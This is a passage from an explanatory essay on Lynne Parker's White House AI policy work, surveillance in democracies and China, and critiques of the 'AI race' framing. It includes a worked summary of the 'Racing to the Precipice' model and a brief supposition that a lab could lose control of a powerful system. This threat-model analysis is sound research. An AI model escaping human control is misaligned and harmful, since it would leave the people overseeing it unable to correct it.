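The argument for leadership is more persuasive for countries that are still choosing a supplier. Feldstein found Chinese companies exporting AI surveillance technology to at least 54 of the 90 countries he studied. In NPR's *When it comes to the dangers of AI, surveillance poses more risk*, Paul Scharre of CNAS said that China had sold policing and surveillance technology to more than 80 countries and trained officials from over 30, some of which then passed laws like China's. If American equipment were better, some of these governments might buy it. But they would still need laws limiting its use, and Scharre said that democracies had no competing model to offer. This supports Parker's 2021 position, that democracies should work on rules together, more than it supports her 2020 position.

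### Do democratic checks work?

Democracies use these tools too. Later in 2019 Feldstein published an index of 176 countries, which found that at least 75 were using AI for surveillance, including 51 percent of advanced democracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies. The index records whether a government uses the technology but does not separate lawful uses from abuses, so a city's smart traffic cameras can count as much as the surveillance in Xinjiang. Rich countries can also afford more equipment. The figures show that owning the technology is a poor guide to how a country is governed, not that democracies are as repressive as autocracies.

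American immigration officers' use of facial recognition is a more direct test of Parker's contrast between democratic values and surveillance. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media reported, based on leaked emails, that Immigration and Customs Enforcement was using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app compares the image with government databases. According to a Department of Homeland Security document that the site published later that year, people could not refuse a scan. Illinois and Chicago sued the department in January 2026 and said that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times. Parker was back at OSTP when the app came into use, but that office doesn't direct immigration enforcement.

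Defenders of Parker's contrast can reply that courts, elections and a free press restrain democratic governments. Scharre made a similar point, saying that democracies were "certainly" not doing what China does and that American and European citizens had pushed back against police use of facial recognition. Several of the American examples support him. Elected officials passed the city bans, journalists exposed Mobile Fortify, and a state and a city were able to sue the federal government over it. In China, a man who hung banners calling for elections from a Beijing bridge in 2022 is said to be still in detention, according to Weber.

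But these checks are often slow. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false facial recognition match. In June 2024, the city settled his lawsuit and agreed to limit how its officers use such matches. Feldstein recalls that Americans learned only in the 1970s how widely the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency had spied on civil rights protesters and political activists. The checks also have gaps, since a city council can restrict its own police but not federal officers.

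Democratic values also depend on people being able to find out what the government is doing. In January 2026 the United States withdrew from the Open Government Partnership, an international body promoting transparency that it had helped found in 2011. America Labs' *Statement on US Government Quitting Open Gov’t Partnership* (2026) reports that eleven civil society groups had asked the partnership in March 2025 to review the United States for "rolling back" its commitments. Membership was voluntary, so leaving did not change any American law, but those groups lost one way to press the government.

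The two systems differ in what people can do about surveillance once they discover it. A lawsuit is easier to win if a law already limits what officers may do with a face scan. The principles Parker promoted in 2020 set no such limits, and the sector-by-sector regulation she preferred in 2022 would not create them unless it also covered the police and immigration agencies.

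## What changed in 2025, and is "race" the right word?

Parker came out of retirement to rejoin OSTP on January 20, 2025, the day Trump returned to office. A month earlier, he had named her executive director of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, and counselor to Michael Kratsios, his choice to run OSTP. Physics World's *Trump nominates AI experts for key science positions* reported that scientists welcomed both appointments, unlike some of Trump's others. By February she was OSTP's principal deputy director, its second-in-command. The Senate didn't confirm Kratsios until March 25, according to the House Science Committee (2026), so the office had no confirmed director for her first two months.

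Parker announced her departure in mid-August, less than three weeks after the White House published the AI Action Plan. She wrote in a LinkedIn post, quoted by MeriTalk, that she had come back "with one goal", to help the office start quickly under the new administration, and was now "passing the torch". Dean Ball, an OSTP adviser who played a large role in developing the Plan, announced his departure the same week. Parker's exit does not appear to have been a protest, since she listed the office's work on AI among her achievements and had described her assignment as short.

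FedScoop reported Parker's exit on August 12, 2025, and by October the East Tennessee Economic Council's biography, *Lynne E. Parker, Ph.D* (2025), described her as a former White House official. Some online reference pages still list her as in office.

### What she said that year

Parker said very little on the public record in 2025. Her clearest statement is in a February press release from the White House, *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). She said the administration wanted the United States to be the "undeniable leader" in AI, and called the coming plan the first step in "securing and advancing American AI dominance". She hadn't used "dominance" in her 2019 slides, and Trump had made it official policy a month earlier, so the word probably came from him.

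Her farewell post is more personal but covers less policy. She mentioned AI education, drones and a "gold standard" for science, and ExecutiveGov's *OSTP Principal Deputy Director Lynne Parker Announces Retirement* adds hypersonics and nuclear policy. Neither outlet quotes her on China. In November, the Tennessee AI Advisory Council (2025) scheduled her to give a 15-minute overview of the AI Action Plan, but the agenda doesn't record her views on the plan.

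Parker was second-in-command at OSTP, which led the Plan's development, so she probably had some part in it. But Trump had assigned the work to his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and his national security adviser. The men who held those posts in July, Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, signed the Plan. How much of it Parker drafted or edited is unknown, so it would be a mistake to treat it as her writing.

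### From leadership to dominance to a race

The official language became more combative between Trump's two terms. The White House's 2019 order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's scientific, technological and economic "leadership position" in AI. The January 2025 order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

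The word "leadership" still appears in the new order's title and opening section, so Trump may have regarded it as interchangeable with "dominance." But a country can lead a field by a little while others also do well in it, whereas dominance implies that the others depend on the leader or can't challenge it.

In 2019 Trump also repeatedly paired American advantage with civil liberties and privacy, and called for collaboration with allies. The 2025 order, which is much shorter and mostly about undoing President Biden's AI policies, mentions none of these. Trump did add "human flourishing" to the purposes of American dominance, and required AI systems to be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

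Neither order contains the word "race". The word appeared in the Plan, released on July 23. The policy archive AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gives its full title as "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". A photograph in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* (2025) shows Trump speaking that day at the "Winning the AI Race" Summit. The White House ended the Plan's introduction by declaring that the race "is America's to win" and calling the document a "roadmap to victory".

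Officials then used the new vocabulary to describe earlier policy. In *AI've Got a Plan*, his statement to a Senate subcommittee that September, Kratsios (2025) dated Trump's first steps toward "American AI dominance" to 2018. The word "dominance" does not appear in the 2019 order, which Kratsios had worked on.

Federal AI programs changed less in 2025 than the language used to describe them. The Plan supports the National AI Research Resource, which Parker's task force designed, and calls for OSTP to write a new version of the research strategy she first worked on in 2016. It also calls for worker training and better access to federal data. It warns that other countries have "raced ahead of us in amassing vast troves of scientific data". Parker made a similar complaint about China in 2020, though she was talking mostly about data on citizens. The similarity doesn't show that she wrote the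 passage, since these were standard items in federal AI policy by 2025.

### Three versions of the race

People often mean different things by an "AI race." Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a version that spread among US officials after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can, would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whichever country built it first would gain a lasting advantage. This version is a race in the ordinary sense because it has a finish line and one winner.

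Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, gave a more commercial definition in September 2025. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), he said the aim was for most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. That aim is measurable, but it has no finish line, because a country can gain customers one year and lose them the next.

Parker has used the word "race" herself. In March 2026, seven months after leaving office, she gave a keynote in Nashville called "Winning the AI Race: The TN Advantage". *AI Tennessee Summit’s main takeway* (Turner, 2026) reports her saying that the race would be won by "who learns to use AI well" rather than by whoever builds the biggest systems. She thought Tennessee was "uniquely positioned" to win. Turner's account doesn't mention China, and the competitors seem to be other states and organizations. The organizers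 had first scheduled the talk for January, before a winter storm, and advertised it under a grander title, "National Vision for Winning the AI Race" (Biefeldt, 2026, *Inaugural AI Tennessee Summit has been postponed due to weather concerns*).

*Lessons for Heartland States from the AI Tennessee Summit*, by Heartland Forward, a group that studies the economy of the central United States, called her talk a "useful reframing". The talk didn't need White House approval, but Parker was speaking to a Tennessee audience at an event that grew out of the program she founded. Tennessee can't outspend California on computing power, so a speaker there has good reason to say that the biggest systems won't decide the outcome.

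The critics below are arguing with the race framing and not with Parker. Their objections apply with different force to the three versions.

### Do the two countries want the same thing?

Calling the competition a race implies that both countries have the same goal. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) summarizes a podcast conversation between R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and two Brookings China specialists, Kyle Chan and Ryan Hass. It concludes that the race framework "flattens and oversimplifies" what each country is trying to do. Private investment drives American AI and has produced advances in large models and in agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Chinese AI development follows state plans, and Beijing wants cheaper, more efficient computing and a chip industry that doesn't depend on foreigners. Brookings judges that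 China leads in "physical AI", such as robotics, the field Parker came from.

Chinese policy documents support much of this. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. It set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A government with those targets could be content with models slightly worse than America's if factories and hospitals used them widely. In that case, anyone comparing only each country's best model would misjudge how well China is doing by its own standards.

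But China's aims are ambitious. In 2017 the State Council said it wanted the country to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has talked about going beyond it to superintelligence. American companies have the same ambitions. The American government also shares China's interest in adoption. The Plan says the "limited and slow adoption of AI" is holding the country back more than any shortage of models.

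Rivals with different goals can also obstruct each other. A ministry that buys Chinese cameras doesn't buy American ones, and a chip sold to a Chinese laboratory may end up helping the Chinese military. The different-goals objection is therefore strongest against the idea of a sprint to AGI between two governments. It is much weaker against Krishnan's version, because both countries plainly want foreign customers. "Rivalry" would describe that situation better than "race".

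It hardly weakens the case for the program Parker spent most of her career on. Public research money, trained workers and shared computers for universities would be useful to Americans even if China had no AI industry. Her 2026 definition of winning, learning to use AI well, is closer to the goals of AI Plus than to a contest to build AGI first.

### Does racing make developers careless?

Another objection is that competitors in a race save time by skipping precautions. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, researchers connected with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modeled this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

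In the model, several teams compete to be the first to build a very powerful AI system. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its system works without causing a disaster. A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 minus its "enmity", which ranges from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

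Suppose team A has a capability of 1.2 and team B has 1.0, each knows the other's capability, and both have enmity of 0.5. If A takes every precaution, its safety is 1 and its score is 0.2. B can beat that score by setting its safety just below 0.8. Winning that way is worth about 0.8 to B, while letting A win is worth 0.5, so B cuts its precautions. A then has to cut its precautions too to stay ahead.

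The teams stop cutting safety when A's level falls to 0.4. To win, B would have to cut its own to 0.2, which would make winning worth 0.2 to B. Letting A win is worth the same, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so B gains nothing by cutting further. A wins with a 60 percent chance of disaster, although both teams would have preferred A to win with full precautions.

In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Changing either number changes the danger:

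| A's lead | Enmity | A's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams tends to increase the danger and, to their surprise, that giving teams more information about each other's capabilities does too. Teams that know they are close have a strong reason to cut corners, but may hold back if they don't know. This finding is a problem for the Plan, which directs US agencies to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign AI projects.

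In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued that race rhetoric is dangerous even if nobody is racing. It can persuade other countries that they must join in, and it makes people less willing to stop and discuss how to use the technology safely. They also worried that the winner of a race might hold far too much power. In the Oxford model's terms, such rhetoric raises enmity, and raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster in the example from 60 to 80 percent.

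Defenders of American leadership can cite the same table, in which doubling A's lead makes the outcome exactly as safe as halving the enmity does. A country that is well ahead can be careful without falling behind, and it can write the tests and technical standards that others adopt. This is a serious argument for staying ahead, and it fits Parker's program, which included standards from the start.

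But companies build the leading systems, and they also race each other. Even if the best Chinese model is six to nine months behind, OpenAI has no spare time when Anthropic or Google may be only weeks behind it. A national lead produces caution only if something obliges all the American companies to use it that way. Regulation could do that, and in 2021 Parker praised a comprehensive law. The Plan instead argued that American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" if the country is to stay ahead. It also called for federal research into understanding and controlling AI systems, but such research produces better precautions without requiring companies to take them.

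The passage about red tape used the word "leadership", not "race". OSTP had made much the same argument in February 2020, when official language was milder. Dropping the race metaphor would therefore not be enough to answer Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, since officials can use any talk of staying ahead as a reason to avoid rules.

Parker's Nashville talk challenges a basic assumption of the Oxford model, that safety always slows development. Turner reports her view that the fastest adopters will be those with the most trust, "rather than the least governance". She made the same argument in 2021, and it is right about some kinds of risk. A hospital won't keep using a diagnostic tool that makes obvious mistakes, so the careful developer gets the sale. The argument is weaker for dangers that buyers can't see or that fall on other people. A customer who wants help with software has no particular reason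 to check whether the same AI system could help a stranger make a weapon, and the Oxford model was about disasters that hit everyone.

### Could the United States win and still need China's agreement?

Some AI risks cross national borders. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a powerful system, or a terrorist used a freely available Chinese model to design a pathogen, Americans could die no matter how far ahead US companies were. Mark Beall, who had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, argued before a House committee in June 2025 that such shared dangers call for agreement with Beijing.

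China and the United States had begun discussing the risks of AI before 2025. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain in November 2023, acknowledging that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that month to hold official talks on AI, and their representatives met in Geneva in May 2024 but published no agreement. In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

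The Lima statement is short, and neither side can check that the other is keeping to it. It was easy to make because neither president wanted to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A limit on training dangerous models would require both countries to give something up, and it would be harder to verify than most nuclear treaties because satellite images show missile silos but not what a data center is computing. Those who distrust Beijing can reasonably say that an agreement nobody can verify would bind only the side that keeps its word.

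They can also say that rivalry doesn't rule out agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting missile defenses in 1972, in the middle of an arms race that both took seriously. A lead might even help, because a country that is behind has more reason to accept limits on the one in front. But the race framing makes agreement politically harder, because a president who has promised victory has to explain why he is bargaining with China. One section of the Plan is also about countering Chinese influence in the international bodies where some of that bargaining might take place.

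Three days after the White House published the Plan, China's premier, Li Qiang, used a conference in Shanghai to propose a world organization for cooperation on AI. The proposal could have been a sincere offer, a way to win influence over the rules, or both.

Parker's approach to other countries doesn't help much here. She wanted like-minded democracies to share research and, by 2021, to regulate consistently. Agreements among such countries are easier to reach, but they leave out the Chinese government, whose cooperation Beall was asking for. Technical standards are the part of her program that comes closest to including it. American and Chinese engineers already sit on the same international committees for AI standards, where they can agree on how to test a system without their governments having to trust each other.
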